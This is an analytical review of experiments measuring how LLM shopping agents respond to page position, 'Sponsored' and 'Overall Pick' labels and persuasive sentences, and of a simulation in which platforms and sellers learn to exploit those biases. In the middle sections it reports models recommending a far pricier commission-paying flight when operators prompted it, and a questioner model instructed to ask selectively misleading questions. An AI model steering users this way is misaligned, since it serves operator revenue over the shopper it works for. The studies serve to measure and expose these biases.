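Shuffling only the positions would have left the same stapler cheapest on every page, so nobody could have told whether an agent chose it for its price or its brand. Random prices make each product a bargain on only some pages.

### The conditional logit, term by term

Allouah and colleagues analyse the choices with a conditional logit. It gives every product on a page a score V, which is a sum:

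V = row term + column term + label terms + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + θ

The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

exp(Vj) / [exp(V1) + exp(V2) + … + exp(V8)]

The row term applies to products in the top row, and the column term to products in the first three columns. Position coefficients are measured relative to the bottom row and the fourth column, which are set to zero. Each label has its own term. Rating enters untransformed, but price and review count enter as logarithms, so a 10% price rise changes the scores of a $5 stapler and a $900 washing machine by the same amount.

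The last term, θ, is the product fixed effect, a single number for each product. It captures the appeal that the other terms leave out, such as that of the product's brand, photo and title wording. Including it means the price coefficient comes from comparing the same product at different random prices. Otherwise, a popular brand that happened to be expensive could make the agent look indifferent to price.

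A seller can change some of what θ contains. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one randomly chosen product per category, using only its true features, then reran the same 200 shuffled pages with the new title. In three-quarters of the combinations of category and buying agent, the change in share was not statistically significant. In the others it was large, and one mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. A product preference measured in ACES therefore applies to the listing as written and may not hold for the same product under another title.

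### Which slots the models favour

The estimated position coefficients, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07, are:

| Position term | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |

To turn these into percentages, we can imagine eight products that score the same on everything except position, so that the other terms cancel. For Claude Sonnet 4, the bottom-right slot has a position score of 0, so its weight is exp(0) = 1. The top-left slot scores 1.224 − 0.297 = 0.927, a weight of 2.53. The second slot of the top row scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, a weight of 5.94. The eight weights add up to 22.02, so the model would choose the bottom-right product 1/22.02 = 4.5% of the time, the top-left product 11.5% and the second product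 in the top row 27%.

The same arithmetic for every slot and model gives the following shares. An agent with no position habit would have 12.5% everywhere.

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
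| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, which gets 77% of choices from Claude Sonnet 4, 74% from GPT-4.1 and 59% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their column preferences differ. According to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 leans left, Claude Sonnet 4 favours the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash prefers the right.

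The top-left slot, where the first-listed product appears, is therefore the best position only for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the product in the bottom row, column 3, slightly more often than the one at top left. Claude Sonnet 4 chooses the top-left product slightly less than one time in eight, although its position effects are among the largest in the table. A test for only a first-item preference would have found one in GPT-4.1 and almost none in Claude Sonnet 4.

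The logit describes eight slots with four numbers because it assumes that the top row has the same advantage in every column. If GPT-4.1 favors only the top-left slot, the logit has to spread that preference over the whole first column, which would make the bottom-left slot look better than it is. The individual cells of the table are therefore less certain than the row and column coefficients used to calculate them.

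### How much a slot is worth

Dividing the row coefficient by the rating coefficient gives the extra stars a product in the bottom row needs to make up for its position. This is 1.224/4.913 = 0.25 stars for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A quarter of a star is a moderate difference on these pages, well within the range over which a typical product's rating varied.

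The advantage looks much larger when expressed as a price difference. Allouah and colleagues calculate that a seller who moved up to the top row could raise the price by 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and keep the same chance of being chosen. I would rely more on the 17% than on the other two figures, which come from extending the fitted curve to prices the agents hardly ever saw. Only about one random price in a hundred was double the original or more.

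The price coefficients range from −1.6 to −2.2. For a product with a small share, a 1% price rise therefore reduces sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. Allouah and colleagues note that estimates for people buying particular brands are broadly similar, so the agents don't look unusually price-sensitive on this measure.

### Tests with one best item

A separate set of tests used eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or, in other tests, had a slightly higher rating. Choosing any of the other seven counted as a failure, so an agent that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

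| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One item rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly failed less often, though Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated item about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Allouah and colleagues read the explanations the models gave when they failed. In some cases, the model had not detected any difference between the listings. In others, it had detected one but chose a worse item anyway, sometimes dismissing the low price as a display error or citing a preference for the "standard" one.

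The logit's predictions break down when the products are otherwise identical. According to its coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4, a 10% discount on one of eight identical products should raise that product's share from 12.5% to about 14%, averaged over the slots. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the discounted product every time. An extra 0.1 stars should raise the share to about 18%, but in the test it was 71%.

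This is probably because the logit was fitted to pages where products differ in many ways at once. A choice between a cheap stapler and a well-reviewed one is hard to predict, and the logit applies the same level of noise to all choices. When products differ only in price, the agent takes the cheaper item whatever its slot. The slot percentages above therefore describe how strongly position affects choices between different products with similar overall appeal, and don't predict what an agent would do with eight copies of one product, one of them on sale.

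### What sold on the shuffled pages

Allouah and colleagues estimated market shares by shuffling the positions of listings on 1,000 pages per category, leaving the listings themselves as they were on Amazon. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire on 45% of the fitness-watch pages, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it on about 25%. The standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is far too large to be chance.

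A position habit could produce such a gap, since it pulls every product's share on shuffled pages towards 12.5%. But the pull should be weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose position coefficients are smaller overall than Claude Sonnet 4's, yet Gemini chose the Fitbit less often than Claude did. The gap between these two models almost certainly comes from a difference in how they value the products. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less clear because that model has a strong position habit.

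Two staplers, from Amazon Basics and Arrow, never sold. The two-product example gave two possible explanations for a position habit. The agent may sometimes pick a slot regardless of the product in it, or it may give a bonus to whatever product is there. Each stapler appeared in any given slot on about 125 of the 1,000 pages, so if an agent had blindly picked the same slot even 10% of the time, each stapler would have sold about a dozen times. The lack of sales fits the bonus explanation, because a bonus does little for a product the agent is otherwise very unlikely to choose.

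Such products seem to have been common. In the text-only experiment, the number of observations in the regression corresponds to 49 of the 64 products for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52 for GPT-4.1. Presumably the others dropped out because the logit can't estimate a fixed effect for a product the model never chose.

### The same products as a ranked list

For the text-only version, Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a numbered list of eight products in JSON, a text format for data. They randomized the list in the same way as the grid and used a separate term for each rank, with the eighth as the baseline.

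By the same conversion as before, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight equal products 30% of the time and the last 4%, with a fairly steady decline in between. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27% of the time and each of the others between 8% and 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third most often, 22% of the time, and the first 16%. The Gemini estimates are rough because Allouah and colleagues ran only 100 pages per category for this slower setup, and the gap between the first and third products could easily be due to chance.

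The replication rules out image processing as the only reason position matters. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the biases carry over to the list, and position does have an effect there, but the pattern changes. Claude Sonnet 4 shows no preference for the top-left corner of the grid, yet it strongly favours the first item in the list. A shop therefore can't use results from one page format to predict which slot the same model will favour in another.

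The answer format and the product numbers, as well as the images, may have contributed to the change in pattern. In the grid, the agent had to explain its reasoning before it chose. In the list, it had to give the product's number first and a brief reason last, so it chose before writing any comparison. The list also numbered the products, and a bias toward the number 1 could have affected the choices, as option letters did in Zheng and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

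### One screen and 64 listings

ACES isolates a single choice and leaves out most of a shopping trip. The agent can't open product pages, scroll to further results or read reviews. Real agents may use the list only to decide which products to open, then choose based on what they find on those pages. In that case, position would affect which products the agent shortlists, but perhaps not which one it buys.

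The reported coefficients are also pooled over all eight categories. Pooling is a reasonable way to get a precise average, but it can hide differences between categories. If Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns for washing machines and the edges for toothpaste, for example, the two effects would partly cancel. Separate estimates for each category would show such differences, but with wider margins of error.

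The thousands of pages also draw on the same 64 listings, so the small standard errors don't apply to other products, such as eight headphones that an agent can barely tell apart. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they considered these models too slow for shopping. In Kireyev's hotel experiments, written reasoning changed how heavily models weighed price, and it might also change how they respond to position. But a simple instruction to disregard position left most of the effect in place.

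### A model update that changed the favoured row

Allouah and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, but Google replaced it with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash while they were writing, so they repeated some of the experiments. In a logit with only position and product terms, the top-row coefficient was −0.071 for the Preview, which slightly favoured the bottom row, and 0.586 for the official release, which clearly favours the top.

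The top row's share rose from 48% to 64%. "Reversal" is accurate but a little strong, because the Preview was close to neutral between the rows. The practical effect is still considerable, because a seller who had paid for the top row would have gained nothing before the update and a good deal after it.

The most frequently chosen lamp and toilet paper also changed after the update, and the Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25 percentage points. Positions were random both before and after the update, so a new position bias can't explain such a large drop for one watch. The update must have changed the model's product preferences too.

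The measured defaults of an agent that runs on a company's servers can change while the model's name stays the same, so they should be reported with a date as well as a model name. Allouah and colleagues repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same coefficients as before. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a statistically significant increase that moves the top row's share from 59% to 66%.

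### A market model that holds the position effects fixed

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) builds on these numbers by simulating a shop with one platform, six sellers and an AI agent that buys for consumers. The platform decides how much to rank products by quality and how much by sellers' payments. The sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds of trial and error, the platform and sellers each learn to exploit the agent's biases without communicating. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion".

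The agent does not learn. It scores each product by quality and price and adds fixed bonuses, including one for the top three ranks, an additional one for first place and another for last place. When the platform and the sellers both learn, consumer surplus (here the quality of the purchase minus its price) is 37.1% lower than in a shop that ranks by quality and has no manipulation. When position bias is the agent's only bias, the loss is 29.4%.

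Affonso justifies the constant bonuses by arguing that such biases persist across model families, generations and interfaces, and that agents are a single predictable target because they all respond alike. ACES supports the weaker claim that some position effect has appeared in every model and interface. It doesn't support the claim that agents are a single target, since the three models favour different columns and Claude Sonnet 4 gives no bonus to the first slot of the grid.

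The size of the bonuses is also questionable. Affonso reads ACES as implying position effects 8 to 10 times larger than the variation in quality and price, and sets the simulated agent to match. But in the ACES regression, a rating a quarter of a star higher offsets the row effect for Claude Sonnet 4, and a smaller increase offsets it for the other two models. Affonso also describes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as similar to Claude Sonnet 4 in how often they chose from the top half of the page, but the October 2025 coefficients imply 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, not 77%.

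The Gemini update is the clearest evidence against treating position effects as fixed. A platform could plausibly exploit even a temporary bias by finding out which slots the current model favours and selling those, particularly in ranked lists, where both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favour the first item. But it would have to learn again after each update, and for several agents at once, while Affonso's platform has 20,000 rounds with one agent that never changes. The predicted harm also depends heavily on this bias. When the simulated agent's only remaining bias was its susceptibility to tuned descriptions, consumers ended up 10.3% better off than in the fair shop.

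## ACES: "sponsored" and "Overall Pick" labels at a fixed position

Allouah and colleagues found that, with the slot held fixed, all three of their main models were slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. ACES can test this because it assigns labels randomly and independently of slots. The result is the opposite of the common worry that shopping agents will favour products whose sellers have paid for advertising.

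In the conditional logit, a label with coefficient b multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by exp(b). A product that an agent chooses 10% of the time has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Sponsored" coefficient is −0.135, so the tag multiplies the odds by exp(−0.135) = 0.874. This lowers the odds to 0.097 and the product's share to 8.9%. The table gives the new share for each label and model.

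| Label added to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Only X Remaining" | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The scarcity label, which shops use to hurry buyers, didn't make any of the three models more likely to choose a product. Its effect is statistically clear only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less likely to choose a product with the label.

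The "Sponsored" penalty is small. A price cut of 8% to 14% would offset it, and an extra 0.1 stars, which raises a 10% share to between 15% and 20%, would more than do so. For Claude Sonnet 4, the 95% interval on the new share runs from about 7.8% to just under 10%, so the August data alone barely show a penalty. But the coefficient was negative for all three models again in September, and it stayed negative under two altered prompts. (The September figure for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.330, has a significance mark that doesn't fit its standard error, so it may be a misprint.)

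ACES never puts two of these labels on the same listing. The logit would predict the combined effect of "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" by adding their two terms, but nobody has checked that prediction.

### The same labels in a ranked list

The labels had larger effects in the text-only version of the shop, where a poster by Allouah and colleagues shows them as true/false fields in each product's entry. "Sponsored" lowered a 10% share to 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.8% for GPT-4.1, while "Overall Pick" raised it to 58.4% and 55.6%, respectively. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" raised the share to 72.7%, and the "Sponsored" effect was too small to distinguish from zero with the fewer pages used to test that model.

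Part of this increase has little to do with labels. The price and rating coefficients also grew for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so their choices followed the products' listed features more closely in general. Dividing the label coefficients by the rating coefficient removes this common change. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" was then worth about the same in the grid (0.22 stars) as in the list (0.26 stars), but GPT-4.1's penalty for sponsored products grew from 0.03 stars to 0.16. A field marked "true" may be harder for a model to miss than a small tag in a screenshot, though the answer format also differed between the two versions.

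### The payment also buys a slot

An ad on a live shop usually brings a prominent slot as well as a tag, so their combined effect is what matters to the seller. Suppose a product moves from the bottom row to the top row of the same column and gains a "Sponsored" tag, while a rival stays where it is. The table gives a rough estimate, calculated from the published coefficients, of how much this multiplies the product's odds of being chosen over the rival.

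| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the top row | 3.40 | 2.84 | 1.41 |
| Add the "Sponsored" tag | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Both | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The seller gains a lot with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, even though the tag itself reduces sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag cancels most of the benefit, and the remaining gain is within the margin of error. The September coefficients for Gemini give 1.5 instead of 1.1 because Gemini's preference for the top row had grown.

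Now suppose a researcher studies a fixed page where the whole top row is sponsored, the bottom row isn't, and the products are otherwise equally appealing. If r is the combined factor from the table, the sponsored products' share of purchases is

sponsored share = r/(1 + r)

The sponsored top row would get 75% of purchases from Claude Sonnet 4, 69% from GPT-4.1 and 52% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because only half of the listings are sponsored, the researcher would report that Claude Sonnet 4 strongly prefers sponsored products. But if the researcher removed the tags and left every product in place, the top row's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases would rise to 77%. If the researcher instead placed four tags at random in each trial, sponsored products would get about 47% of its purchases, slightly less than an even share of 50%. The tag therefore slightly reduces purchases, but on the fixed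 page it appears to increase them.

These calculations assume that the "Sponsored" tag has the same negative effect in every slot, which may not be true. An agent might treat a high position as a sign of quality. The tag would then do more harm in the top row than in the bottom one, because it would suggest that the seller had paid for the position. The logit has a single term for the tag, so it averages over any differences between slots. ACES randomizes both tags and slots, so its public data could be used to check for these differences.

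In the ranked list, paying for position can also reduce a product's chance of being chosen. For GPT-4.1, first place raises a product's log-odds of selection by 1.078, but the "Sponsored" field lowers them by 1.815. A sponsored product in first place therefore has about half the odds of the same product unsponsored in last place. For Claude Sonnet 4, the sponsored product in first place still has 3.8 times the odds of the unsponsored one in last place.

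Allouah and colleagues caution that their estimates don't imply that advertising hurts sellers, partly because an ad can bring a product onto the front page. If the agent would otherwise never see the product, any sale is a gain, even if the "sponsored" tag makes the agent less likely to choose it. The value of this exposure depends on how far down the results agents look. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, report that agents search more extensively than people and that a low rank reduces the chance of inspecting a listing less for agents than for people. Paid exposure should therefore be worth less with agents than with human shoppers.

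### When the agent's operator favours the advertiser

Experiments that do find agents choosing sponsored products usually give the agent a reason to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The operator's system prompt suggested that the model prioritise airlines that paid the operator a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other, but 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

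The models probably would not have chosen so many expensive flights without the instruction. When the products in ACES were identical except for price, the newer models nearly always took the cheaper one, even when the discount was only 1%. ACES used different models and products, but the gap between its result and 83% is very large.

Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for a particular airline can't explain the result. But randomizing the airlines doesn't by itself balance the order in which the two flights appear. Without that balance, a habit of choosing by position could shift some of the rates, particularly those near 50%, though only a very strong habit could produce a rate of 83% for a flight at twice the price.

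On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose requests suggested they were well off, and 48.6% of the time to disadvantaged users. This difference looks more like a compromise between the operator's interests and the user's than an attraction to sponsored products as such.

The flight experiment therefore doesn't contradict ACES, because sponsorship means something different in each. In ACES, sponsorship is a label on a listing, and the agent has no instruction to serve anyone but the shopper. In the flight experiment, the agent's own operator has a commercial interest in the sponsored option. The claim that agents over-select sponsored products has some support in the flight setting and none in the ACES setting. Another paper by Wadi and Ma, cited by Li (2026) in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, varies whom the agent works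 for, and its title attributes sponsorship bias to the agent's assigned role.

An operator's interest can affect the choice even if the model making it doesn't know which product is sponsored. Li tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. One model, gpt-6-sol, asked the user a single question about what mattered to them. A separate selector was then given the two products, the question and the answer, and picked a product. Li made each product the sponsored one in turn and kept the rest of the case the same.

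With a neutral question, the selector chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). This stayed at 40% when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from a particular sale but was instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strongest attribute and leave out the rival product's strongest attribute. For example, if two pairs of headphones have equal battery life but the sponsored pair is more comfortable, the questioner might ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who answers "comfort" will probably get the sponsored pair, even if they care most about a third attribute on which the other pair is much better.

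A mild commercial prompt had no effect in Li's experiment but apparently had a large one in the flight experiment. One difference is that the prompted model in the flight experiment made the recommendation itself, while Li's could only ask a question. Li's 40 cases also share one simple template with two products and three attributes, and the harmful version explicitly instructed the model to mislead. Li's experiment shows that an assistant can influence a choice through the question it asks, but gives little evidence of how often real assistants would do so.

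*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is a useful contrast because people, rather than AI agents, made the choices. Participants chose an eBook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored, with no label to disclose it. Some used a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, some used a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and others used a chatbot that actively promoted them. According to Li, active persuasion led people to choose sponsored books substantially more often than search placement did. The design tied position to sponsorship, but there was no label whose effect could be confused with that of position. The experiment measures how well a chatbot can sell to people, not how an agent responds to advertising when it shops for them.

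### Why an endorsement raises choice

"Overall Pick" had a much larger effect than "Sponsored" in every model. Allouah and colleagues interpret this as agents treating the platform's endorsement as credible. That would be reasonable, since a platform may know things about a product that its listing doesn't show, such as how often buyers return it.

In ACES, though, the "Overall Pick" badge goes to a randomly chosen unsponsored listing, so it carries no information about quality. The agent isn't told this, so the experiment measures how much the agent trusts the badge.

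Suppose that on a live shop the badge goes to the best of eight products half the time, and that an agent can't otherwise tell the products apart. If it always chose the badged product, it would get the best one 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it picked at random. In ACES, which assigns badges at random, the same strategy would get the best product only 12.5% of the time. A sensible agent that didn't know this would follow the badge in both places. The large coefficient therefore shows that the badge causes choices, but it doesn't show that following the badge is a mistake. Researchers would need to know how well real badges predict quality to determine that.

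The badge is worth 0.10 stars to GPT-4.1, 0.22 to Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since all three saw the same badge, these differences suggest that some of them give it the wrong weight, unless they differ in how well they can judge products without it.

The altered prompts provide some evidence that agents treat the badge as information about quality rather than automatically choosing the product that has it. One prompt told them to disregard position and judge products by title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". In the ranked list, this cut the "Overall Pick" coefficient by 42% to 51%, depending on the model. When the prompt also said the user was price-sensitive, the badge's effect in the grid fell to almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, while about half of their top-row preference remained.

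The "Sponsored" penalty stayed about the same under that prompt, so price didn't override labels in general. A better explanation is that an agent looking for a low price can read the prices for itself and has little use for a general endorsement.

False endorsements can lead agents to choose worse products, as popularity claims did in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* ACES can't measure this loss in quality because its badge is as likely to appear on a good product as on a bad one.

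*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models from three providers on interface nudges designed for people. Deliberation changed which kind of nudge worked best on the agents, but it didn't make them immune. The reasoning models that ACES left out might therefore respond differently to labels, but it would be risky to assume that they ignore the labels.

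## ABxLab: "best seller" sentences and viewing order across 17 models

ABxLab is a testing framework that researchers at MIT, Tsinghua and Dartmouth released in September 2025. It rewrites a web page's code before the agent reads it, so an experimenter can change a price or add a sentence without building a new shop. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* to test how 17 models respond to claims such as "This product is a best seller!" The 17 include reasoning models such as o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which ACES left out.

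When two products had the same rating and price, most of the models favoured the one with the added sentence. Most also favoured the product they viewed second, whereas earlier experiments had often found a preference for the first item.

### Two tabs and ten sentences

The agent starts with two product pages from a mock store open in separate browser tabs. Its task is to "Add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart", and its prompt includes instructions to visit every tab and write down what it finds. It reads the visible part of each page as text, without images. The run ends once the agent has added a product to the cart or taken ten actions.

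Cherep and colleagues built 50 pairs of products. The two products in a pair come from the same category, their ratings differ by at most 10 points out of 100, and the dearer one costs at most 50% more. The researchers filtered out titles that already contained promotional phrases, then inserted one of ten sentences below the title. There are two of each kind:

- authority: leading experts recommend the product, or it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site
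- popularity: it is a best seller, or more than 50,000 customers have bought it
- scarcity: it is available only for the next hour, or it is a limited edition
- drawbacks: a newer version exists, or the buyer can't return it
- incentives: it ships free, or the buyer gets a second one free

Each pair was tested with no sentence, with the sentence on the first product, and with the sentence on the second. That makes 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 runs per model, but the 500 runs with no sentence only repeat the same 50 pairs of pages.

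The researchers ran all of these tests at three levels of matching. In the first, the original pairs could differ in both rating and price. The second used 50 new pairs with equal ratings, and the third used those same pairs with the prices on the page overwritten to make them equal too. Testing 17 models at all three levels took 76,500 runs, and follow-up tests bring the total above 80,000.

When ratings were equal, being cheaper gave a product an advantage of up to 93 percentage points. Once the displayed prices were made equal, the originally cheaper product had no significant advantage in any model. The agents were apparently responding to the price itself rather than to something that tends to go with it.

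On their project page, Cherep and colleagues call the matched products "otherwise identical". That is too strong, because the two products had different titles and features, and the matching rules didn't cover the number of reviews.

### Order and sentence effects by model

Each effect in the table is the gap, in percentage points, between the two products' selection shares. The shares add up to 100%, so a gap of 40 points means the agent chose one product 70% of the time and the other 30%. The order effect is therefore the same quantity as L in the two-product example, and it is negative when the agent favours the product it viewed second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

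| Model | Sentence: original pairs | Sentence: equal ratings | Sentence: equal ratings and prices | Order: original pairs | Order: equal ratings | Order: equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0* | −5.7 | −35.4* | −53.6* | −42.7* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2* | 43.8* | 55.9* | −9.2 | −38.3* | −23.5* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7* | 29.1* | 38.9* | 2.2 | −25.6* | −17.9* |
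| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5* | 25.8* | 35.4* | −13.6 | −22.1* | −50.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2* | 36.8* | 55.8* | −2.0 | −10.5* | −47.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0* | 41.8* | 57.2* | 7.7 | −6.2* | −13.6* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9* | 44.4* | 41.5* | −2.0 | −19.4* | −34.9* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 88.8* | 92.0* | 92.7* |
| GPT-4o | 30.7* | 34.4* | 62.1* | −10.0 | −26.5* | −39.5* |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8* | −21.1 | −29.3* | −50.5* |
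| GPT-5 | 13.4* | 21.7* | 53.3* | 16.7* | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8* | 18.7* | 25.2* | 6.1 | −16.2* | −27.0* |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 | 7.0* | 11.7* | −0.3 | −18.6* | −43.9* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7* | 5.2 | −2.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1* | 6.2 | 8.7 | 23.1* | −3.2 | 8.5 |
| o3 | 7.7* | 18.7* | 48.4* | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| o4 Mini | 8.5* | 20.7* | 38.5* | 11.1 | −11.6* | −15.6* |

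With the original pairs, viewing order had a significant effect on only four models. At both levels of matching it affected 13 of the 17, and all of those except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product viewed second. Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. The effect was close to zero for o3 and GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, chose the second product about 74% of the time when ratings and prices were equal.

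GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly responded to ratings in the original pairs, but their tendency to choose by position could be hiding a preference for better-rated products. GPT-4.1 Nano's order effect was 89 points, so its rating effect could hardly exceed 11 points. Kireyev requires a model to show low enough order sensitivity before researchers can identify its preferences at all, and GPT-4.1 Nano clearly does not meet that requirement.

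### What "viewed first" means with tabs

The agents didn't choose which product to view first. In the example log that Cherep and colleagues publish, the agent starts on the right-hand tab, takes notes and then switches to the left-hand one. Their analysis always codes the right-hand product as viewed first.

This leaves at least three explanations for the preference. The agent may give more weight to what it read last. It may favour the left-hand tab because that tab comes first in the browser's list, which would be an ordinary preference for the first item. Or it may buy the second product because that page is already open when it finishes comparing. Going back would take an extra action, and the prompt includes a warning against unnecessary actions. All three explanations predict the same purchase, so the data can't separate them. To help tell them apart, an experimenter could start half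 of the runs on the left-hand tab, or send the agent to a neutral page before it buys.

GPT-4.1 Nano's opposite habit may have a simpler cause, which is that the agent adds the first product to the cart without opening the other tab. Researchers could check this in the action logs. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found similar behaviour in a simulated market where businesses send offers to buyers' agents. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time without waiting for another. ABxLab instructs its agents to look at both products, which may be why GPT-4o doesn't favour the first one there.

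### Fifty pairs, probably in one order each

ABxLab measures the effect of the sentences more reliably than the effect of order, because each sentence appears equally often on each product in a pair.

Order is not one of the factors that make up the 1,500 runs. Cherep and colleagues say they randomized the order within each pair, but they describe this as a step in building the pairs, so each pair probably kept the same order in every run. If so, the order effect depends partly on chance. An agent that ignores order and always picks the same favourite from each pair would be expected to view its favourite first in 25 of the 50 pairs. The actual number would typically differ from 25 by about 3.5, which would shift the reported order effect by 14 points.

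All 17 models saw the same pairs, so they would share much of this luck. Standard errors calculated for each model can't correct for that, and the 13 out of 17 models don't amount to 13 independent findings. The table shows some sign of shared luck. Between the original pairs and the pairs with equal ratings, the order effect moved towards the second product for 16 of the 17 models. For GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Scout, this made the effect smaller, which could result from a different set of pairs but not from a habit that grows as products become more alike.

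The comparison between equal ratings alone and equal ratings and prices is better evidence because both used the same pairs. When prices were also equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 10.5 to 47.4 points, and GPT-5 Nano's from 18.6 to 43.9. Effects this large are more than three times the typical chance error. GPT-5 and o3 were close to neutral on the same pairs, so the products viewed second were probably not much better. Several models therefore seem to favour the second tab, but effects of about 15 points or less, such as those for GPT-4.1 and o4 Mini, could easily come from the choice of pairs.

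### What the sentences did

With ratings and prices equal, the sentences moved choices by about 10 to 60 points on average in 14 of the 17 models. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, at 62 points, which means it chose the product with the sentence about 81% of the time. These averages include the two drawbacks with the sign reversed, so a warning on one product counts as a recommendation of the other.

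Averaged over the models, the Wirecutter sentence had the most influence, followed by the sentence offering a free second item and then "This product is a best seller!" All ten sentences had a significant average effect when ratings and prices were equal, but their strength differed widely, even among sentences of the same kind. The effect of one popularity claim is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of another.

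Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers", but some of these sentences change the terms of the purchase. A product is worse if the buyer can't return it, and a good shopping agent should take that into account. The offer of a free second item is a less clear case. It raised selection by 61 points for cookies, where a second pack is useful, but also by 51 points for video projectors, though few people need two. The best-seller and Wirecutter sentences, like the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES, carry no information about quality within the experiment, but the agent has no way to detect that.

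### Why near-ties give labels more room

The sentences' effect on GPT-5's choices rose from 13 points on the original pairs to 53 on the fully matched ones. This could happen without any change in GPT-5's sensitivity to the sentences. In a logit model, a sentence multiplies a product's odds by a constant factor, which changes the probability of choosing that product most when the odds are close to even.

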